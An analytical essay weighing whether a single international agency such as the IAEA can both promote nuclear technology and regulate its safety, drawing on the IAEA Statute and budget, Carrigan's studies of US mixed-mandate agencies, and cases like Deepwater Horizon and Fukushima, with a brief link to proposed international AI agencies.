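# Can one international agency promote a technology and keep it safe? How to judge the arguments

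## What it means to give one international agency both jobs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful ends and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. President Eisenhower proposed such a body to the United Nations in 1953, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. Much of its work is outside nuclear power, such as helping hospitals set up radiotherapy and ministries apply nuclear techniques to farming and water. It also publishes safety standards for reactors and radiation sources, and sends inspectors to account for uranium and plutonium. Member states govern it through a General Conference, which meets yearly and gives each state one vote, and a Board of Governors with 35 seats. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi has been Director General since 2019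 and heads the staff, which numbered 2,556 in 2022.

The General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member on 14 September 2026. According to the Chinese news report *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (华声在线, 2026), the country still had to deposit its acceptance of the Statute before membership took effect, though allAfrica's report on the same conference, *Southern Africa* (2026), already counted it as a member.

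The IAEA has what may be called a mixed mandate, a legal mission that gives one agency both promotion and safety work. Promotion means spreading the use of a technology through assistance, training, equipment, planning help or public advocacy. Safety work aims to prevent accidents and harm to health through standards, reviews and advice to regulators. Whether one body should do both is an old dispute in nuclear policy. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence because several proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on the IAEA. Such an agency would be an intergovernmental body that sets or checks safety rules for advanced AI.

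### Where the Statute puts each job

The Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), puts promotion first. Under Article II, the Agency "shall seek to accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to health, prosperity and peace. The article's one restraint is that the Agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. Article II does not mention accidents or safety standards.

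Safety appears in Article III, which lists what the Agency may do. The first four functions are promotional: encouraging research and practical use, supplying materials and equipment (including electric power), spreading information, and training experts. The fifth is the check against military use. The sixth, Article III.A.6, authorises the Agency to set standards of safety for "protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". A critic could argue that safety comes second, since promotion is an objective that the Agency "shall seek" while safety is one item on a list of permitted activities. The order of the list is weak evidence for this, because the drafters did not rank the functions and an agency can treat the sixth as seriously as the first.

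The scope of Article III.A.6 matters more than its position in the Statute. The Agency must provide for its standards to be applied to its own operations and to operations that use materials, services, equipment or information it has supplied. Elsewhere, the standards apply only if a state, or the parties to an arrangement between states, ask for them. Under Articles XI and XII, before the Board approves a project that a member has asked the Agency to assist, it must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. Once the project is running, the Agency may require the safety measures it prescribes, send inspectors to check that the state observes them, and suspend help or take back equipment if the state does not correct a failure. On paper, the Agency therefore has its firmest authority over safety where it is also the supplier. A defender will see this as good design,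 because helping with a project gives the Agency access to it. A critic will point out that the Agency is judging projects it has chosen to support.

### Safety and safeguards

English makes it easy to confuse two of the Agency's tasks. Safety concerns accidents: a reactor that overheats, a radiotherapy source that burns a patient. Safeguards are checks that a state has not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. A plant can be perfectly safe and feed a bomb programme, or be honestly civilian and badly run. (Nuclear security, the protection of material and plants against theft and sabotage, is a third task, which the IAEA budgets together with safety.)

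The two tasks also rest on different law. Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, traces the difference to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017), a talk for the Agency's sixtieth anniversary. Parties to the treaty that have no nuclear weapons agree to accept IAEA safeguards, so they are legally obliged to let inspectors count their fuel rods. No treaty gives the Agency a comparable right to inspect for safety, so its safety work depends far more on what governments will tolerate at a given moment.

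Grossi's June 2026 statement to the Board describes some of the IAEA's safety work (IAEA, 2026). He praised the shift at Barakah, a nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, for its response to an emergency, and noted that the IAEA had trained the operators for it. The safety work also includes the Vienna emergency centre, which he described as working around the clock, and experts on standby. He reported separately on a state's NPT safeguards agreement, which is a different question from safety.

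People use "dual mandate" for promotion combined with safeguards and also for promotion combined with safety, and an argument that works for one pairing may fail for the other. One argument is that states comply in return for help. Safeguards did involve such a trade. Hibbs recounts that, after the NPT enlarged the inspection workload, states with advanced nuclear technology and states without it agreed to let assistance money grow alongside safeguards money. For safety, it is much less clear what states give in return for help, except in projects that the Agency itself assists. Another argument is that a promoter will be strict because it fears scandal. This has some force for accidents, which frighten customers everywhere, but less for diversion, because damage to reactor sales will not deter a government that secretly wants a weapon.

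The dispute over money is mostly about combining promotion with safeguards. In July 2026, on the anniversary of the Statute, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) quoted Article II and complained that a "hyperfocus on safeguards" absorbs most of the regular budget and leaves assistance to depend on extra contributions. This complaint can be checked against the IAEA's figures in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), which put the operational regular budget for 2026, funded by member states' assessed contributions, at €436.1 million.

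| Programme, 2026 | € million | Share | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 39% | Safeguards |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% | Serves all |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 11% | Promotion |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% | Promotion |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | Safety (€7.3 million of it for security) |
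| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | Promotion |

Verification is the largest programme, at 39% of the budget, or half if administration is left out. The three promotional budget lines together receive about €127 million, three times what safety and security receive.

The sorting in the last column is rough, because some programmes mix promotion with safety. The nuclear power programme helps states with public outreach and planning for new reactors, but it also covers radioactive waste and the dismantling of old plants, which a safety body might well claim. The overlap is larger in the technical cooperation programme, which gives member states equipment, training and expert help. Its projects are funded separately, and the IAEA expected €129.1 million for them for 2026. The budget assigns €34.1 million of that to safety subjects such as radiation protection, waste and the safety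 of installations. The regular budget for safety, excluding security, is €35.4 million, so technical cooperation provides about as much safety money as the regular budget does. This is evidence both that the two jobs are hard to separate and that a good part of the safety work depends on a budget whose purpose is promotion.

The budget is not growing enough to ease the competition for funds. Member states kept the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, observed that the draft update for 2027 also kept the budget flat in cash terms, and counted this as a further cut of 3.8% after inflation.

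### Capture and the rule of separation

Capture happens when a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry or states it oversees. It can happen without bribes, because officials depend on the industry for information, have the same training as its engineers, and may hope to work there later. They also hear from the industry every week, but rarely from the people an accident would harm.

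Critics of a mixed mandate argue that it adds a second pressure on safety work, from inside the agency. Suppose that an IAEA safety expert visits a country planning its first reactor and finds that the national regulator has too few trained inspectors. A blunt report might delay the project by years. Colleagues in another department have spent years helping the country to plan it, and both departments answer to the same Director General and Board. Somebody has to decide how blunt the report will be, in an organisation whose first written objective is to enlarge the use of atomic energy. Over decades of such decisions, the critics argue, safety gives way a little each time, out of outsiders' sight, even without corruption or pressure from companies. Their charge is that this arrangement makes capture a more likely outcome, and that it can also produce soft safety work without any capture.

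Outside influence can also come in a more ordinary way, through the Board, which approves the publication of the Agency's safety standards. Under Article VI of the Statute, the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" sit on the Board by designation rather than by election. These tend to be the states with the largest nuclear industries. They also know the most about what goes wrong in reactors, which is a legitimate reason for seating them.

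Hibbs is not convinced that the conflict is fundamental. He describes a 2006 IAEA seminar for about two dozen states newly interested in nuclear power. Before it, the head of an East African delegation told Hibbs that his country planned to have a plant in ten years. Four days later, the delegate thought it would need thirty. An agency bent on selling reactors would be unlikely to leave him with that impression. The story is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but one delegate's remark about a timetable cannot show how the Agency behaves when a finding would embarrass those running a project already under way. Hibbs also accepts that the IAEA, "like every nuclear power country", has to keep promotional work separate from normative and regulatory work.

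Under a rule known as effective separation, a state must keep its nuclear regulator apart from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, makes this an obligation for every party. The IAEA serves as the convention's secretariat, and its own safety standards include the same requirement for governments. Yet the IAEA has promotion and safety under one chief and one governing board, an arrangement that a state would find hard to justify.

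The usual reply is that the IAEA advises while states regulate. A national regulator licenses and inspects plants and can shut them down. The IAEA can do none of this to a member's power station, and its Statute requires it to respect states' sovereign rights. Effective separation protects the independence of licensing decisions, which the IAEA does not make.

This is legally correct, except that, as already noted, the Agency may prescribe safety measures and inspect for them on projects it assists. It is a weaker defence of the arrangement, because advice can carry weight without legal force. Hibbs reports that governments whose companies sell reactors now urge newcomer states to invite a review mission, even before the first plant is complete. On these missions, international experts compare the state's practice with IAEA standards. A government that refused might look as if it had something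 to hide. If a favourable review reassures the public, a review that is too kind does harm even though no licence depends on it. The reply also shows at most that the combination is permissible, while somebody designing a new agency wants to know whether it is wise.

### Four defences and what would count against them

Defenders of the mixed mandate give four reasons to think the two jobs help each other, or at least do not harm each other. Each reason depends on a claim about how experts, states or companies behave, so it is possible to say in advance what observation would count against it.

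1. Promotion and safety need the same scarce experts, so splitting the agency would leave both halves weaker. It would count against this to find safety bodies with no promotional work that recruit and keep competent staff, or a mixed agency in which the people doing the two jobs hardly overlap.
2. Benefits attract members, and membership brings states under safety rules that they would otherwise ignore. It would count against this to find that states take the assistance and run their facilities no more safely than before, or that they accept the rules just as readily where nobody offers them anything.
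3. An industry needs a good safety record in order to grow, so a promoter has its own reason to be strict. It would count against this to find promoters who, while their industry was expanding, weakened rules or kept quiet about hazards because strictness would have cost them.
4. An agency that cannot enforce its rules offers little to capture. It would count against this to find companies or governments working hard to shape the agency's standards, reviews or public statements, and gaining by it.

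For all four, the evidence has to concern promotion and safety. Success in safeguards is not evidence about accidents, for the reasons given above. The evidence also has to be comparative, because two separate agencies might have done worse than a mixed agency with a poor record, and a mixed agency with a good record might owe it to strong national regulators.

The second and fourth defences are also in tension. If joining brings a state under rules that change how it runs its reactors, the agency has enough influence to be worth capturing. If its rules are too weak to make it worth capturing, it is hard to see how the benefits have improved safety. A defender can resolve this by arguing that influence over a state's habits is of little use to a company that wants a lenient rule, but that claim needs its own evidence.

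## What national regulators show about combining promotion and safety

This kind of comparative evidence exists mainly for national governments, which run many agencies, some with a single mission and some with several. Critics of mixed mandates also take their best-known cases from national regulators. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also leased the seabed to oil companies. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Politicians in both countries blamed the combination of roles and began reorganising the regulators within months.

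Two disasters cannot settle whether one agency can both promote an industry and keep it safe, because nobody holds an inquiry into such an agency when its industry has had no accident. Carrigan tried to correct for this in his Harvard doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), later a book, by comparing agencies across the US federal government.

### Scores for 144 American agencies

Carrigan took his scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Budget examiners worked out the grades together with the agencies, which could appeal. Half of each grade measured how far the programme had met its goals, and Carrigan used only that half. He matched 1,062 programmes to the 144 agencies that ran them and gave each agency a score between 0 and 100, the average of its programmes' scores weighted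 by funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

| Type of agency | Agencies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |
| Mixed: regulatory programmes only | 38 | 49.0 |
| Mixed: other programmes only | 38 | 48.2 |

Mixed agencies averaged nine points less than all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. They scored about 24% below the agencies that only regulate and 15% below those that do not regulate. (A review of the later book from the Cato Institute puts the shortfalls at 32% and 17%, but those are the percentages by which the other groups outscore the mixed one.)

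Other differences between agencies might have produced the gap. The administration of George W. Bush ran the scheme, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. A difference in reputation as large as that between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior was associated with about 11 points. Carrigan therefore controlled for funding and for political leaning, as rated by academics, journalists and think-tank staff. In a separate test he compared agencies only with others in the same department, so that differences in leadership or lobbying between, say, Education and the Treasury could not explain the result. The gap was about 9.5 points in both tests, a fifth of the average mixed agency's score.

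The last two rows of the table are evidence against the view that promotion comes at the expense of safety. If mixed agencies neglected regulation to please industry, their regulatory programmes should have done worse than their other work, but both fell short by about the same amount. The shortfall also did not depend on how much of its budget an agency spent on regulation. Mixing as such was not the problem either, since agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other programmes scored about as well as everyone else. The one clear exception was agencies that deliver services to the public through their own staff.

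A common explanation for the lower scores of mixed agencies is that people with several missions do not know which one matters, a condition scholars call goal ambiguity. Carrigan tested this with two surveys of federal employees, from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 210,000 replies. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, against 32% elsewhere. Allowing for this difference cut the gap in scores from 9.5 points to 8.2, so unclear goals explained about a seventh of it. They explained none of it when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department. One survey question is a rough measure of confusion, but two other versions of the measure gave similar results.

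The scores are limited evidence about safety because they record whether a programme met its goals, and a programme with unambitious goals can meet them easily. The Cato Institute's reviewer raised the opposite worry, that a heavy-handed regulator might score well while ruining an industry. The scores also do not count accidents. Carrigan expects a lax regulator to have both low scores and more failures, which is plausible, but he did not show it.

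The study also compares different agencies rather than following any of them through a merger or a split, so the gap of a fifth is not the improvement to expect from dividing a given agency. Legislators may give several missions to one agency because the work is already tangled, and tangled work may go badly under any structure, as Carrigan points out. The gap would look too small, however, if politicians had already broken up the worst mixed agencies, because those left in the data would make mixed agencies look better than they are.

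A "mixed" agency in this sense need not promote anything. It can be a regulator that also collects statistics or funds research, whether or not that work benefits the industry it regulates. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) addresses the dispute over promotion and safety more directly. It again used a broad set of federal agencies, and found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities, which helps to explain the poor results. This is the critics' best statistical support, since an agency that helps an industry grow and also holds it to safety rules must support and restrain the same firms. It also narrows their claim, because the problem should be much smaller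 for an agency that supports one group and restrains another.

### Goals that conflict and tasks that help each other

Carrigan distinguishes an agency's goals, which are the purposes of its work, from its tasks, which are what staff do each day. Two goals can conflict even when the tasks behind them depend on the same information, as happened with US offshore oil before 1982. The Bureau of Land Management sold the leases, and the Geological Survey managed them afterwards and collected the revenue. This split led to quarrels over jurisdiction and a backlog of applications, and made it easier for companies to take oil without paying for it. Interior Secretary James Watt set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to fix these problems by combining the two agencies' offshore work, and congressional appropriators and government auditors welcomed the merger.

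The other half of the argument is that conflicting goals can do harm. The economics behind it concerns what happens when an employer can observe one part of a person's job better than another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* gave the standard treatment in 1991. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

An inspector has a 40-hour week in which she must help operators with their projects and check their plants for faults. Each extra hour on either job achieves a little less than the one before, so suppose that each job's value to the public grows with the square root of the time she gives it. If the public cares equally about both, the best week is 20 hours of each. Her superiors, however, judge her by what they can see. They see a finished project, but when she finds a fault early, nothing happens, so suppose they notice only half the value of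 her checks. If she spends *h* hours helping and *c* hours checking, she looks best when √*h* + ½√*c* is largest, which happens with 32 hours of help and 8 of checks. She can have this incentive without being bribed, and even if she believes in both jobs. If her superiors then double the reward for finished projects, the week that makes her look best includes only a little over two hours of checks.

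Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can do more harm than a flat salary, because they pull effort away from the part that nobody measures. They also concluded that it can help to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another.

Suppose the agency divides the week between two part-time inspectors, one who only helps and one who only checks, with 20 hours each. Checking rises from 8 hours to 20. But an inspector has to know how a plant is built to check it. The helper learns this while helping, whereas the checker now has to learn it separately. If that takes her five hours, 15 hours of checking remain and the split was worth making. If it takes more than 12, fewer than eight remain and the single inspector was doing more for safety. Which arrangement is better depends on how unequal the rewards for helping and checking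 are and how much knowledge the two jobs share. We can't infer either from the fact that the goals conflict.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, whose 1999 work Carrigan draws on, give a reason why effort might drop in both jobs at once. Officials work hard partly to show their ability to superiors and future employers. When one official does several jobs, observers find it harder to tell talent from luck in the results, so hard work does less for her reputation and she does less of it. This would explain the equal shortfall in Carrigan's scores better than the idea that agencies neglect regulation in favor of their other work, although his data cannot show that it is the reason.

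*Clarity or collaboration* (*Journal of Theoretical Politics*, 2017), a version of work in Carrigan's thesis, models the trade-off formally. A politician decides whether one agency or two should do a regulatory job and a non-regulatory one. A single agency can move its effort between the jobs as circumstances change, but it may misread which job the politician cares about more. The more the politician wants both jobs to succeed, the better a choice the single agency is. When outside events affect the two goals in unrelated ways, the freedom to move effort is most valuable and misreading the politician does the most damage. Both effects are smaller when events help or hurt both goals together. When events tend to help one goal and hurt the other, two agencies are usually better.

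Nuclear power fits none of these conditions neatly. A serious accident sets back both the industry's growth and its safety record, and in that case combining promotion and safety is fairly harmless. A rush of reactor orders brings growth but stretches the inspectors, and the model then implies that the two roles should be separated. Under the model, the choice therefore depends on which kind of event the agency will mostly face.

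*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews research on arrangements between one undivided agency and two separate ones. Leaders can keep two missions apart inside one organisation by putting staff in different places, hiring from different professions, or running separate procedures and computer systems. Each method helps staff focus but gives up some of the shared knowledge that was the reason for having one agency. Leaders can also put one mission first. Observers of the US Forest Service, which must protect wildlife and produce timber, found that it had prioritised timber and hired and trained staff accordingly. Its scattered rangers knew what was expected of them, but the forest's other uses suffered.

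After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress reached a compromise on the Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and supervises banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and others defended combining the two roles. They argued that the Federal Reserve's knowledge and expertise made it uniquely able to oversee large banks, and that contact with banks improved its monetary decisions. Congress let it keep supervision but created a Vice Chairman to represent that role on the board. Congress also moved consumer protection into a new bureau, formally inside the Federal Reserve, whose head the President appoints. The IAEA has a similar compromise, with a safety department that is separate from the promotional ones but under the same Director General.

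### Splits after failure

The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two jobs as the IAEA, but it could also impose binding rules on the plants it oversaw. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the expansion of nuclear power to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The split shows what American legislators thought of combining the two jobs, but not whether or how much the combination had harmed safety. Carrigan, who recounts the episode, doesn't compare safety before and after.

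In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was a separate body inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power. An IAEA mission had reviewed the agency in 2007. After the Fukushima meltdown, critics argued that its place in the ministry had made it less willing to be strict with the power companies, and that officials, politicians and the industry were too close. Prime Minister Naoto Kan and others called for the agency to leave the ministry. By mid-August the government had announced a plan to merge it with the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, and put the merged body under the Environment Ministry.

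In one respect, the Japanese case resembles the IAEA more closely than the Atomic Energy Commission does, because the inspectors and promoters worked in separate units under the same minister. If the critics were right, separating the units within one ministry was not enough to protect safety. A second body outside the ministry did not prevent the accident either, but its role was advisory. The obvious alternative explanation is that a government committed to nuclear power would have put pressure on any regulator, inside or outside the ministry.

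Carrigan develops that rival explanation for the Minerals Management Service, which he studied in far more detail than the others. The agency's roughly 1,600 staff collected revenue from oil and gas on federal land and at sea, leased offshore areas for drilling, and regulated the drilling. A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that these three missions conflicted and that he would divide them. By October 2011, separate bodies handled revenue, energy development and safety.

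Critics had evidence of a close relationship with industry. The department's inspector general reported in 2008 that nine employees in a programme that sold the government's share of the oil had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from companies. A 2010 report described inspectors at a Louisiana office who, until 2007, had accepted lunches, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. An employee there said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had friends in the industry from childhood. Creating a separate safety agency does not remove this everyday kind of capture, since the new agency would recruit in the same towns.

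Carrigan assigns almost no blame to the agency's revenue work. Critics had argued that an agency funded by oil income would not want to slow production. Carrigan found that, in practice, the revenue staff worked far from the engineers and investigators. In September 2008, Colorado had 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff but only 5% of its engineers and investigators, while Louisiana had 0.4% of the former and 69% of the latter. The fees that helped fund the agency came from leases that were not yet producing, so, as Carrigan and Poole point out, it would have gained by refusing companies permission to produce.

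Leasing and safety regulation, however, shared a division and much of their information. Carrigan grants that the conditions for conflict existed, but says safety gave way because of politics. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents pushed for more oil and gas from American waters through hearings, budgets, laws and looser bans on drilling, and opinion polls showed that the public wanted more too. The Clinton administration gave awards that encouraged regulators to cooperate with companies. Spills had been rare since the late 1970s, which made the risk easy to forget. Carrigan doubts that a regulator with a single purpose would have acted very differently under such pressure, and he thinks critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had tried.

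The argument is persuasive about where the pressure came from, but less persuasive as a defence of the structure. An agency that both leases and regulates can move money and attention from one to the other without attracting much notice. By Carrigan's own account, this agency did so at the expense of its safety and environmental mission. To get the same shift from two agencies, Congress would have had to openly underfund one of them. Carrigan concedes that separation can help to the extent that it shields officials from political demands. Structure and politics probably both contributed, with the combined division making it easy for the agency to give politicians what they wanted.

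Carrigan also expected the split to have drawbacks. The Interior Department wrote in its own plan that the new planning and safety bodies would need "close program coordination", and coordination had been the trouble before 1982. He finished his thesis in May 2012, too early to judge how the new arrangement performed. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he still warned against the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster. Politicians who must be seen to act will find a reorganisation attractive whether or not the old structure caused the failure.

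### From national agencies to an international one

The budget office's regulatory category covered programmes that use regulatory action to reach their goals. The IAEA does not issue licences or impose fines, and most of its safety work is standards, training and advice. By that classification, it would look less like Carrigan's mixed regulators and more like the agencies that combine several non-regulatory functions, most of which scored no worse than the rest. A defender can fairly say that the 9.5-point gap is not evidence about the IAEA.

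The 2018 finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns supporting and restraining the same target. The Agency does this most clearly in the projects it assists. It comes close when it sends a review mission to a country whose nuclear programme its other staff are helping to plan. Carrigan's evidence suggests that critics should concentrate on these cases. The same staff face much less conflict when they advise a country that receives no promotional help or set a radiation standard for hospitals everywhere.

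The problem of the lopsided week arises wherever superiors can see help more easily than prevention, whatever the agency's legal powers, and it may be worse in an agency without enforcement. A national regulator can at least point to violations found, fines collected and plants shut down. These measures are imperfect, but they show strictness to the people who decide on budgets and staff promotions. An international body can count its review missions and training courses, but those counts measure activity. Because the body visits by invitation, counting missions may even reward reviewers whom governments are glad to see again.

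Carrigan's model has one politician, whereas the IAEA answers to more than 180 governments that want different things. Many joined for the assistance, and some have reactors to sell. It is much harder for the agency's staff to work out what these governments want most than it was for the officials in Carrigan's surveys to work out what their politicians wanted. But not all members have an interest in lax standards. A state that has no reactors but lies close to a neighbour's plant has good reason to want strict ones, and it has a vote in the General Conference.

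The case of the offshore regulator shows that politicians who want growth can get it from almost any structure, which is a problem for both supporters and opponents of splitting the IAEA. If the agency's members are the main source of pressure, moving its safety work to a new organisation with the same members would leave that pressure in place. A split would achieve more if the new body also had different voting rules, its own money, or a duty to publish its findings whether or not the state concerned agreed. But defenders of the present arrangement cannot assume that governments which promote nuclear power at home will correct a promotional bias at the IAEA.

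The IAEA has national regulators as a second line of defence, which the Minerals Management Service lacked. Under effective separation, each member state with nuclear plants should have a regulator that can reject lenient IAEA advice and impose stricter rules. Where that regulator is experienced and well staffed, the IAEA's mixed mandate probably does little harm. In a country building its first plant, the regulator may have learned much of what it knows from the IAEA, and is poorly placed to notice when the advice is too lenient.

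## Do the two jobs need the same experts?

The first of the four defences is that promotion and safety need the same scarce experts. Most people who understand reactors or radiation sources well enough to judge their safety also know how to build and use them.

The argument is older than the IAEA. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was the first to state it clearly. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American policy on atomic energy. Acheson brought in a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation.

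### The staffing argument of 1946

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every activity they considered a step towards a bomb, including uranium mining and the reactors that make plutonium. Nations would keep the less dangerous work. The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because an inspector who found a national uranium mine would have to work out what the ore was for. If only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium, the existence of any other uranium mine would be a warning sign.

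The consultants also had "a very practical" reason for making one body responsible for both development and enforcement. They thought an agency with only "negative and repressive functions" would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". Their example was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the plants that separated uranium-235 were so large and used so much power that an inspector in 1946 could have looked for those features alone. They warned that this might not always be true, and gas centrifuges later made much smaller plants possible.

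The consultants also wrote that a job of policing and inspecting "would neither attract nor hold" able scientists. Elsewhere in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they made the milder claim that an agency that also did development work would have a far better chance of recruiting good people.

The board had no evidence for either claim and could hardly have had any, because no international nuclear inspectorate existed. Its members may have been too ready to believe that good people wouldn't want to work as inspectors, because their own careers were in building things. Lilienthal's corporation built dams and power stations, and Charles Thomas, another member, came from the chemical company Monsanto.

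The consultants were writing about bombs, which today would come under safeguards. Their point about knowledge still applies to some extent to accidents, because a new reactor design can fail in ways that inspectors trained on older ones do not expect. But by development the consultants meant designing and running reactors and prospecting for ore. The IAEA runs no power stations, and its promotion consists largely of training, equipment and planning help. An official who spends a year on a ministry's electricity forecasts learns little about how a cooling pump fails. Helping a hospital install a radiotherapy machine is closer to what the consultants had in mind, since treating the patient and protecting the staff both require knowledge of doses and shielding.

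National regulators provide a partial test of the claim about recruitment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had no promotional job since the split of 1974, and it has still been able to employ reactor engineers. Agencies that only regulate also had the highest average score in Carrigan's data, though there were only 11 of them. But a national regulator can recruit from its own country's industry, and its legal powers may make its jobs more attractive than an advisory job in Vienna. The consultants' claim may therefore still hold for an international body with no power to enforce, even if it is wrong about national regulators.

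### When help makes the standards binding

For most purposes, a state may choose whether to follow the IAEA's safety standards, which the agency called "non-binding" in a 1996 paper for its General Conference.

This changes when a state accepts the Agency's help. The IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960) turned the Statute's powers over assisted projects into working rules, which the IAEA revised in 1976. Under the 1960 rules, a state that wants help describes the operation and, where appropriate, proposes safety standards for it. The Agency judges whether these standards are consistent with its own and equally effective, and can demand changes.

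The state and the Agency then sign an agreement in which the state accepts the Agency's basic safety standards, which set maximum radiation doses and fundamental principles, and any specialised regulations that cover the work. The state promises only to "endeavour" to follow the codes of practice, which give more detailed guidance. Alternatively, it can commit to other standards that the Agency has approved. The rules don't cover operations with very small amounts of radioactive material, or help that doesn't contribute substantially to the work. The state remains responsible, and the Agency accepts no liability.

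These obligations cover only the operation that receives the help. A hospital could meet them all in a country with no radiation law, no inspectors and no list of the radiation sources in its other hospitals.

### The Model Project

By the early 1990s the IAEA knew that many countries were in roughly that position. Its Radiation Protection Advisory Teams were groups of experts who assessed a country's arrangements and advised its authorities how to improve them. The IAEA Bulletin (2006) reports that the teams carried out more than 60 missions from 1984 to 1995 and found widespread weaknesses.

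The Agency then learned that the advice had achieved little. In a 1993 survey of states in the technical cooperation programme, it found at least 52 whose radiation protection fell short of its standards, and the teams had already visited most of them. Paulo Barretto, an IAEA director for technical cooperation, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that states were, for whatever reason, not following the advice, and that more of the same help would not motivate them to follow it. The Agency had not been short of money or people. From 1989 to 1998 it spent over $54 million on radiation protection in 97 developing countries and trained 4,147 of their scientists and technicians.

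This is a problem for the pooled-expertise defence. The Agency sent its experts and they identified the problems, but most of the 52 countries still had inadequate systems years later.

In 1994 the Agency added a new kind of project to its programme, the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure. It started with six countries, and planners expected to add five or six a year, but after the survey they raised the number to 52. By September 2004 there were 91. Each government had to approve an action plan that set tasks and a timetable for both sides before work began, and to appoint a coordinator with authority to make decisions. Besides giving advice, Agency staff helped to draft laws, briefed ministers and members of parliament, and carried out training inspections with local officials. They also supplied model laws that countries could adapt and software for tracking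 radiation sources. Over ten years the Agency spent more than $43.3 million on the project.

The final version of the project had five milestones:

1. a radiation law, a regulator, an inventory of sources, and a working system for authorising and inspecting them;
2. control of the doses that workers receive;
3. control of the doses that patients receive;
4. protection of the public and the environment, including the handling of radioactive waste;
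5. plans and equipment for emergencies.

The Agency had allowed five years for the whole programme. According to a second article in the IAEA Bulletin (2006), countries took six years on average to reach the first milestone alone. Parliaments were slow to pass laws, elections replaced the ministers who had made the commitments, and wars stopped work already well under way. *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety* (Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira), an account by IAEA staff of where 87 countries stood in June 2004, adds that tight budgets drove trained people out of the new regulators.

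| In place by June 2004 | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Radiation law that meets the standards, or nearly through | over 80% |
| Regulations for the most hazardous uses | over 75% |
| Inventory of major radiation sources | over 70% |
| Regulator with legal powers and effective independence | 65% |
| Enough qualified staff at the regulator | 60% |
| Working system for authorising major sources | over 50% |
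| Working system for inspecting major sources | over 50% |
| Dose monitoring for the most exposed workers | over 80% |
| Monitoring of workplaces | about 50% |

Countries did better at passing laws than at inspecting. One would expect this from a project that handed out model legislation, since a government can adapt a text once but has to pay inspectors every year. By the Agency's count, 48 of the 87 countries (55%) met the essential requirements of the first two milestones, ranging from 40% in Africa to 68% in Europe. Most participants had yet to do much of the work on patients, the public and emergencies. Mrabit and colleagues called the progress on the first milestone "much lower than originally expected", while the IAEA Bulletin described the same results as an "overwhelming success".

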